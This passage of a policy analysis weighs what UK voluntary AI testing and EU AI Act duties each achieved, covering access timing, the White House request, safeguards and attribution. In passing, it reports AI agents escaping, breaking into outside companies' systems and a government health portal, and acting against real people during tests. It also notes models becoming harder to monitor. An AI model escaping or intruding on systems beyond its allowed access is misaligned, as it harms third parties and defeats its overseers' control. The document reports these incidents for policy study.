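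Meta also differs from the signatories in ways that matter for safety. Six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, took the top six places in Wang and colleagues' scoring, each with at least 60%. Meta was one of them, so on that measure it was more careful than most. Yet it scored 0% on protecting its model weights, which is unsurprising because it was then giving away the weights of its leading models. A company that does this may also be more likely to refuse a code with strict security commitments, so any difference between Meta and the others could come from its business model rather than its refusal to sign.

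Wang and colleagues also found that companies that signed the White House commitments earlier tended to score higher. Signing early may have given them more time to act, but they may also have signed early because they were already doing most of what the commitments required. Comparing signatories and non-signatories of the EU Code would raise the same doubt.

Amazon and Mistral have signed the Code and have no announced testing partnership with AISI, so they might fill the top-right cell, with the AI Act but without AISI. It is hard to be sure, because the government does not publish a full list of the models AISI tests.

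AISI's choice of models also makes attribution harder. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* quotes a letter in which AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute's relationships let it test models that "represent industry-wide capability jumps". Developers would test those models hardest in any case. If Anthropic tests more than Mistral, the difference may reflect how capable its models are, but a comparison would credit it to AISI.

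Both regimes affect even Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, which look the most detached from them. AISI tests some of their open models without asking permission, and the AI Act applies to any models they place on the EU market. These developers also answer to a different home government, so there is little reason to think their testing would have followed the same trend as OpenAI's.

There are also very few companies to compare. Even if a good comparison group existed, it would contain two or three developers, so a change at one of them, such as hiring a new head of safety, could affect the result.

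### British and European users

The UK is outside the EU, but British users are not a clean comparison group because the companies sell one model worldwide. They train it once and do most of their testing before release, so a user in Manchester gets largely the same model as a user in Milan, usually with the same safeguards. A biological test that a company runs before launch therefore applies to the model used in both places.

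*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a paper on how governments might regulate the most advanced models, mentions the "Brussels Effect" and the "California Effect", in which companies voluntarily follow EU or Californian rules elsewhere. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which examined the draft AI Act, explained that the more companies outside the EU a rule reaches, the larger the share of the market it affects, and the more likely companies are to apply it everywhere. The draft reached some companies outside the EU, but did not extend as far as the EU's data-protection law.

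If a model refuses dangerous requests equally often in London and Paris, the EU rules may have had no effect, or they may have changed the model for everyone, including people in London. AISI's work creates the same ambiguity, because if it finds a flaw and the developer fixes it, French users get the fix too. Comparing users in the UK and EU therefore can't reveal even a large improvement if it spreads worldwide.

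The clearest difference in access to models in 2026 was between US and foreign nationals, not between Britain and the EU. The US temporarily blocked the release of Anthropic's latest models to foreign nationals, as reported in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, and this affected British and European users alike.

### How each regime can change the other's effect

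The invented example has so far left out interaction, the extra change that comes from facing both regimes at once. Interaction seems likely in one real case.

According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), the Commission's first formal requests asked what access developers give external evaluators and what they do with those evaluators' recommendations. These questions could cover developers' dealings with AISI, which is an external evaluator and makes recommendations.

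On its own, AISI can find a flaw and report it privately, but a developer that ignores the report faces no legal penalty. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI has identified dozens of vulnerabilities in this way before models were released. Now that the Commission asks what developers did with outsiders' recommendations, a developer that ignored AISI may have to explain itself to a regulator that can fine it for a misleading answer. The prospect of that question can influence the developer even if the Commission never sees AISI's report.

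AISI can also strengthen the EU rules. The Code makes an exception to outside testing for signatories that cannot find a qualified evaluator, but this is harder to use if a well-funded government institute is willing to test the model. The Code's commitment on outside testing may therefore have more effect on companies that work with AISI than on those that don't.

Interaction also makes it harder to say what "the UK effect" means. In the invented example, if the trend added 10 points, AISI alone would have added 5, the AI Act alone would have added 5, and their interaction added another 20, then the share in 2026 would have been 55% without AISI instead of 80%, so British ministers could claim 25 points. The share would also have been 55% without the AI Act, so the Commission could claim 25 points too. Both claims would be correct, but they add up to 50 points, while removing both regimes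 would have lowered the share by only 30.

The credit each regime gets also depends on which started first. AISI started before the EU's duties began, so adding up the changes in order gives AISI five points and the AI Act 25. If the EU had acted first, the same method would give AISI 25. No amount of evidence could settle which split is right, because 20 of the points come from the two regimes together.

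The EU rules could also weaken voluntary testing in the UK. Outside evaluators' reports can end up with the AI Office, so a developer worried about how the Office would use a bad result might give AISI less access or insist on stricter confidentiality. It might also decide that a private firm's test satisfies the Code and that it no longer needs AISI's. There is no public sign that this has happened, but a developer would probably not disclose it.

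The little direct evidence available does not show that the EU rules helped AISI at first. Charnock and colleagues note that AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic released the model in September 2025, after signing a Code that treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests. This is weak evidence about the longer run. The Commission could not enforce the rules for almost another year, and Anthropic may have met its commitments through other tests.

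The two regimes also increasingly share methods. Several national institutes and independent evaluators already use Inspect, AISI's free testing software. Christoph writes that an international network whose members include the UK, the EU and the US is developing common approaches to testing and documentation. If the AI Office orders an evaluation, its contractors might well run it on AISI's software, using methods that officials from several governments agreed on. Any changes the developer then made would be partly an effect of AISI's work.

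Farrell (2026), in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*, argues that Europe needs AISI's speed and expertise together with the EU's power to enforce. His case assumes that good tests achieve more when a regulator can act on them. If he is right, governments have less reason to worry about which system deserves credit and more reason to make the two work together. But the EU and the UK would still need some idea of what each system contributes when they set their budgets.

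### Other pressures on the same companies

The trend in the formula includes everything else that affects a company's behaviour. In 2026 companies faced many other pressures, and several pushed in the same direction as the British and European ones.

The US government tests many of the same models through CAISSI, a Commerce Department centre. According to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, and has had no permanent director for months. CAISSI probably has more influence than its budget suggests, because American developers have to care what their own government thinks. In September the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI, and Anthropic appears to have complied.

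CAISSI has also stopped publishing its research, and two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI staff to report informally to a White House office. Outsiders therefore have even less evidence than in 2024 to separate the American effect from the British one. The two effects may not be separate anyway. When Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced in October that AISI was testing the latest models, AISI was working with the US government as well as the developers.

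Associated Press also reports that in September President Trump asked leading AI companies to police themselves under a voluntary safety pact, though his administration has not said how it will monitor them. The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic have also been promoting independent evaluation firms. If outside testing increases in 2027, the Commission may attribute it to its August questions and the White House to the pact.

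American states add binding rules. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state, and disclose how far they used outside evaluators to assess catastrophic risks. Much of this overlaps with the EU Code, so a developer that publishes more about its outside tests may be doing so to comply with California's law, to follow the Code, or because one document can satisfy both. New York has passed a similar law. In November, Henna Virkkunen of the Commission told ECO that several US states were also investigating the incidents involving escaped AI agents.

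Those incidents gave companies reasons to change that had nothing to do with regulation. A developer whose agents have broken into another company's systems has to think about lawsuits, customers and its own staff. The Commission seems to expect such changes. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a report that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices in response to the incidents. Unless the companies also explain why they made each change, the AI Office won't be able to tell which changes they would have made without it.

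AISI's own incident in July further complicates attribution. After agents in AISI's tests acted against real people, OpenAI said it would review how it handles outside evaluations. AISI did affect a developer here, but not in a way the government would cite as a success.

Rising capability may be the most important pressure. Anthropic decided not to release Mythos Preview publicly because the model was so good at finding security flaws. The company would have had no reason to withhold an earlier model that could not do this, whatever the regulators did. Farrell notes that at about the same time OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, which he considers similarly capable, and planned a much less restrictive release. Both companies had agreements with the British government and had signed the EU Code. If Farrell is right that the models were similar, the two regimes cannot explain why the companies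 chose differently.

More capable models also change what a given amount of testing achieves. In the same questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, the Commission asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. If those reports are correct, a developer could test more every year, under pressure from the UK, the EU and the US, and still understand its newest model less well than the previous one.

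## What the comparison can still show

The comparison can show whether British or European officials were first to run GPT-6 Astra, because answering that does not require a counterfactual. It cannot show how safe the model would be if the AI Security Institute (AISI) or the AI Act did not exist. Some outcomes, such as early access, are specific to one government, while others, such as the model's safety, are the same for everyone who uses the model.

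| Outcome | Who it belongs to | Can the UK and the EU be compared on the same model? |
|---|---|---|
| When officials could run the model | One government | Yes |
| What their access included | One government | Yes, where the terms are public |
| What officials learned | One government | Partly, because most findings are secret |
| What they published | One government | Yes |
| How well the safeguards resist attack | All users | No |
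| How much harm the model does | All users | No |

Comparing how Britain and the EU dealt with one company over one model holds most other factors constant. The company, the launch date and the commercial pressures are the same on both sides, so any difference in access must come from the governments. That difference may not come from their laws, because Britain and the EU also differ in staff, experience and relations with Washington. The comparison therefore shows what access each government got, but often doesn't explain the difference.

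### Is negotiated access faster?

In every case that outsiders can check, AISI got an American model before any EU body did. Farrell notes that AISI published its tests of Anthropic's Mythos Preview within six days of the announcement, and a month later no EU body had the model. AISI was testing Mythos 5 by July, and ENISA had it by September. The gap was smallest for GPT-6 Astra, which AISI tested before release and ENISA received about a week after.

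That makes three models from two companies, with the same result each time. The EU has not published tests of any of them.

But ENISA also negotiated its access, so comparing these cases means comparing one negotiation with another. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission said in June that access to models would become mandatory "where necessary" from August. There is no public sign that the Commission has yet ordered a company to provide access.

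Other European governments were as free as AISI to negotiate access to Mythos but got much less. A voluntary approach was clearly not enough to get a government access quickly.

Farrell's explanation is that the British government built AISI to move fast. It could offer technical experts double the normal civil service salary by counting the cost as research spending, and it approved whole classes of jobs at once to speed up hiring. AISI's experts also had a short route to senior politicians. The AI Office hired its technology specialists on one-year contracts renewable for up to six years in total. About 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety in June, according to Pisonero Hernández.

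Compulsory access is still likely to be slower, because the AI Office will usually ask for documents first. After the agents escaped in the summer, it received the companies' replies in late November, about four months after they disclosed the incidents, which is long enough for a developer to replace its flagship model.

The evidence supports high confidence that AISI gets access to models sooner than EU bodies do. The broader claim, that negotiation is faster than legal compulsion, is probably true but untested. The Commission's first compulsory evaluation would provide the first direct evidence on it.

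### Is it easier to withdraw?

The White House's request in September 2026, and its reversal in October, affected British access in a way similar to a test doctors sometimes use when they have only one patient to study. The doctors stop a treatment, watch what happens, and start it again. If the symptoms return and then disappear, the treatment probably made the difference.

| Developer | Up to early September | Mid-September to mid-October | After the reversal |
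|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AISI tested Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, but did not get Mythos 5.1 at launch | Reportedly held back Claude Opus 5.5 | No public confirmation for a named model |
| OpenAI | AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release | Reportedly held back GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Google | AISI had early access to recent models | Not named in reports of the request | AISI was testing Gemini 4 Argon |

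This experiment is messier than a doctor would accept. The best evidence for "off" comes from Anthropic's case, because AISI's director confirmed that the institute did not have Mythos 5.1, but the date of the White House request is unknown. The best evidence for "on again" comes from OpenAI's case. Neither company publicly confirmed both "off" and "on again". AISI had also paused its riskiest cyber tests until the last days of September, so a missing result from that month could be due to the pause or to a lack of access to the model.

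AISI's work with Google is a rough check on whether AISI's own problems caused the whole interruption. If they had, that work should have stopped too, but AISI was testing Google's newest model on the day ministers announced the reversal. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because nobody has published the date when the test began.

The episode does show how easily access can be interrupted. A request was apparently enough, with no public order or law behind it. The White House's reported reason was the security of American systems, so AISI could not have kept its access by doing better work.

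The early access restored in October was also limited. The Straits Times reported that American developers could now share models early with Britain without running afoul of the Trump administration. Developers can still decline, so AISI needs both the company's consent and the US government's tolerance each time it seeks early access to an American model.

How long this lasts depends partly on why the Trump administration changed its mind. Lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, reportedly played a part. But two days before news of the reversal, Trump's AI task force had said developers must report security incidents, which suggests the administration was already softening its position. Ministers could try lobbying again if it worked, but Britain has less reason to expect the same result next time if American policy was changing anyway.

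AISI had been testing models before release since at least February 2024, and the 41 days between the launch of Mythos 5.1 and Narayan's announcement amount to about 4% of that period. But the interruption covered Mythos 5.1 and, reportedly, three other new releases. Access matters most in the weeks around a launch, so a short break at the wrong time can cause AISI to miss a whole generation of models.

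The EU's law did no better than the UK's voluntary testing. ENISA had no access to Mythos 5.1 either, although the Commission's powers had been in force for a month. The American export restrictions in June shut out both British and European users. The Commission has little power over a model that Anthropic offers only to American organisations, and Anthropic would have to obey an American export ban even if the Commission fined it.

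A legal duty does change the consequences of refusal. OpenAI and Anthropic faced no penalty for withholding models from AISI, but a company that refused the Commission access to a model on the EU market would risk a fine. Reports of the White House request did not mention the documents that companies owe the AI Office, so companies presumably still had to provide them.

Britain can therefore almost certainly lose access at short notice. It is fairly safe to conclude that a legal right would be harder to lose if the company changed its mind, but there is no evidence that the right would hold if Washington objected.

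Officials on both sides seem to see dependence on foreign technology as part of the problem. In October Narayan planned to argue that Britain should develop more of its own technology to have a greater say, LBC reported. Virkkunen said Europe needed its own foundation models to avoid depending on American and Chinese ones, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*.

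### Do legal duties reach more companies and last longer?

The first half of this claim is the easiest to check. On 9 October, Virkkunen said the Commission had sent safety questions to about ten companies with the most advanced models, and questions about copyright and training data to about 20, TVN24 reported. The recipients included Chinese firms. In the UK, Narayan told Parliament in July that AISI got early access to recent models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. Microsoft has had an agreement with AISI since May.

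Questioning a company is a much weaker check than testing its model, so the Commission may learn less about any one developer by writing to ten of them than AISI learned about GPT-6 Astra. Developers have also failed to meet some of their duties. Training-data summaries are missing, and OpenAI did not report its RubyGems incident.

But the Commission can use questions to press for better testing at companies that might never invite AISI in. Virkkunen said that the Commission had enclosed guidance on how outside evaluations should be done. AISI has announced no agreement with Meta, for example, but the AI Act applies to the company. eWeek reported that a misconfiguration during testing by the security firm Irregular had let a Meta model reach the internet and exploit a flaw in an outside service.

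Neither approach covers a model that a developer keeps out of Europe. But AISI can test open-weight models without anyone's consent, and this is probably the most durable access any government has.

It is harder to judge whether legal duties last longer than voluntary arrangements, because the EU's duties are so new. By December 2026 they had applied for 16 months, and the Commission had been able to enforce them for four. AISI's voluntary testing was by then nearly three years old and had survived a change of government, a change of name and one American intervention.

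The EU's rules also allow a small test within the EU, because the Code of Practice is voluntary and the AI Act is binding. The Commission's list of signatories in September 2026 was shorter than the first press counts, so a few companies may have left the Code, but any that did still have all their duties under the Act.

Laws can change too, and the EU amended the AI Act less than two years after it entered into force. But that process took place in public, and no company could start or finish it by a private decision. The EU rules almost certainly cover more companies than the UK's voluntary testing does. Their duties will probably also last longer, but this judgment rests more on how legislation works than on anything that has happened yet.

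### Did either regime make models safer?

This claim matters most to the public, but it is the hardest one to settle with the comparison, because a fix that a developer makes for one government reaches users everywhere.

The best evidence for AISI comes from its own attacks on two models' protections against biological misuse. The later model's protections took far longer to break. The EU has no comparable measurement, only the Commission's general claim that its talks with developers helped.

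Better safeguards do not necessarily make a model safer overall, because the model itself may have become more dangerous. Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, took five months to design, build and secure. The Jakarta Post reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours. This is presumably its fastest run, since Help Net Security reports a much longer median. During testing, both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra did original security research, forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools. AISI had not seen this on its earlier simulated networks, and it described the results as a lower bound on the models' ability.

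AISI ran those tests with the cyber safeguards off, so they don't show how well the versions on sale contain that ability. AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which is one of the things a government most wants to know. Evaluators testing before release typically work on development checkpoints (versions saved during training), as Hurel and colleagues explain, so the public may get a different version.

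The September request cannot show whether AISI's tests made models safer. If they did, the models AISI missed should have been worse, but a few weeks is too short for the public to see the difference, even if AISI's work is very valuable.

The arithmetic is simple, with invented figures. Suppose that in every model it tests AISI finds one serious flaw that the developer would have missed. Suppose also that each unfixed flaw has a 5% chance of causing a public incident within a few months. If AISI missed four models, the chance that nothing happened would be

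0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81

or about 81%. If AISI's tests were useless, missing them would cause no incidents at all, so the chance would be 100%. A quiet autumn is almost as likely in one case as in the other. Someone who started out thinking that the tests were equally likely to be vital or useless should move only from 50% to about 45% on "vital". On these figures AISI would have to miss about 59 models before anyone could be 95% sure of seeing even one extra incident.

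Incidents also become public slowly. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health data portal in June, but officials disclosed it only in late September, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. If a model that AISI did not test in September causes harm, the public may not know until 2027. Even then, the harm would not show that testing would have prevented it, because agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems during the summer, when AISI was testing both companies' models.

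Government testing never stopped altogether. The US government wanted to review the models first, so American officials were presumably reviewing them while British officials waited. Developers had also trained and protected these models after years of feedback from AISI, and a request in September could not undo that.

AISI has probably strengthened some safeguards, and moderate confidence in that seems fair. It is unknown whether the EU's rules have done the same. No available evidence shows whether either regime has made the models on sale safer overall.

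### Tracing one change to one regime

An outsider who can't measure a regime's total effect may still be able to trace a particular change to it. The best places to look are developers' own documents, such as the system card that accompanies a model or the safety framework that a company publishes under the Code.

A system card that only acknowledges AISI's testing shows little more than that a test took place. A card would show more if it reported, for example, that AISI found a way past the biology filter in early May, that the company retrained the filter a week later, and that AISI then repeated the attack and failed. A reader could reasonably credit AISI with that fix, because the card identifies a flaw, places its discovery before the fix, and includes a retest. Even then, the company's own staff might have found the same flaw a month later, so AISI's testing may have led to an earlier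 fix rather than an additional one.

A company can cite the Code in its framework for something it was already doing, so the citation alone doesn't show that the Code changed its practice. An element that is new to the framework and specific to the Code, such as the forecast of when the company will pass its highest risk tier, is better evidence, unless another law requires the same thing.

Some disclosures are easier to trace to one set of rules because only one government could have received them. OpenAI told the Commission about the Hugging Face attack before it became public, and a report linked from Euractiv describes this as a notification under the AI Act. Without the Act, OpenAI would have had much less reason to tell the Commission. This is good evidence that the EU rules led to the notification, but OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident, so the rules did not reliably produce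 notifications.

The clearest British case is OpenAI's review of outside hacking tests after AISI's incident in July. A separate failure at Irregular the next day also contributed, so AISI's incident was not the only cause.

Counting traceable changes will also miss some of what testing achieves. According to Hurel and colleagues, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives outside evaluators three functions: confirming that the developer's own tests are sound, checking the developer's safety claims with independent methods, and adding to what the developer's staff can do. A test that confirms the developer's result may be valuable even if it leads to no change.

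How far to trust a developer's account depends on what it claims. A statement that AISI tested a model is fairly reliable, since AISI could contradict it. A statement that the company fixed a flaw because of AISI is less reliable, because it depends on the company's motives, and even its own staff may not know whether it would have made the change anyway. Crediting a government tester also makes a product look better checked, and citing the Code helps a signatory show that it complies with the Act.

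Admissions against the speaker's own interest deserve more weight, such as AISI's report on its own agents' misconduct and the Commission's acknowledgement that OpenAI had not reported the RubyGems incident. A company's silence proves little, because it may prefer not to say that a government found a flaw in its product.

The Commission's AI Office could ask developers why they changed a particular safeguard and whose finding prompted the change. It could get better answers than anyone else, because a company that gives the Commission incorrect or misleading information in reply to a formal request risks a fine. The answers would still be self-reports, and probably confidential, but a company would have more reason to be accurate than it does in a press release.

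### What each policy reading relies on

People who have followed the same events draw three different conclusions about what governments should do, each based on facts that can be checked.

The case for keeping testing voluntary relies on AISI's record. AISI gets the leading models early, often with their safeguards off, from the three developers that Narayan named. British access also returned in October without a new law. This argument is strong as long as the most dangerous models come from companies that cooperate and Washington allows them to. Business Standard reported that British officials played down the September request and stressed how closely the two governments were working. The reversal a few weeks later partly supports their view, but a longer interruption, or a serious incident at a company outside the scheme, would count heavily against it.

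Supporters of a statute, including the parliamentary committee that proposed one in November, point out that the access disappeared easily and that some companies have never agreed to take part. Their best argument may be that the White House made a request, not an order, so a company with a legal duty to submit its models to AISI could have told Washington that it had no choice. The same duty would have achieved much less against a binding export restriction like the one in June, because an American company would obey American law. The value of a statute therefore depends on whether Britain expects American requests or binding orders.

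Farrell argues for combining British expertise with European powers. He mainly wants Brussels to copy AISI by raising pay, hiring faster, offering longer contracts, and giving technical staff quick access to political leaders. This assumes that money and administrative rules can reproduce AISI's speed. The evidence for that is decent, although AISI also started nearly two years before the EU's duties applied and had a close relationship with the American companies.

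The EU has begun to move in this direction. The AI Office appointed a scientific adviser in July, filling a post that was still empty when Farrell wrote in April, and put out a €9 million tender for outside model evaluations. In its *Call for participants*, the European Commission asks experts for advice on embedded evaluations, which usually means evaluators work inside the developer. If developers accepted them, EU officials could get closer access to a model than AISI usually has.

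An actual joint system, in which AISI tests models and the Commission acts on the results, would be harder to arrange. Britain wants a political role distinct from Brussels's, as NDTV Profit notes, and the prime minister, Andy Burnham, has offered it as an "honest broker" between nations. A joint system would also have had no more access to Mythos 5.1 than the separate ones did.

Farrell's most ambitious proposal would require developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to get authorisation before launching them in the EU. EU law already requires checks before sale for AI systems used in areas such as employment and law enforcement, but not for these models. The change would alter the comparison with the UK, because developers could not launch in the EU until the regulator had enough evidence, and AISI would lose much of its advantage in speed. It would also give American developers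 a reason to launch elsewhere first, and the Mythos case has already shown that the EU can do little about a model that its developer keeps in its home country.
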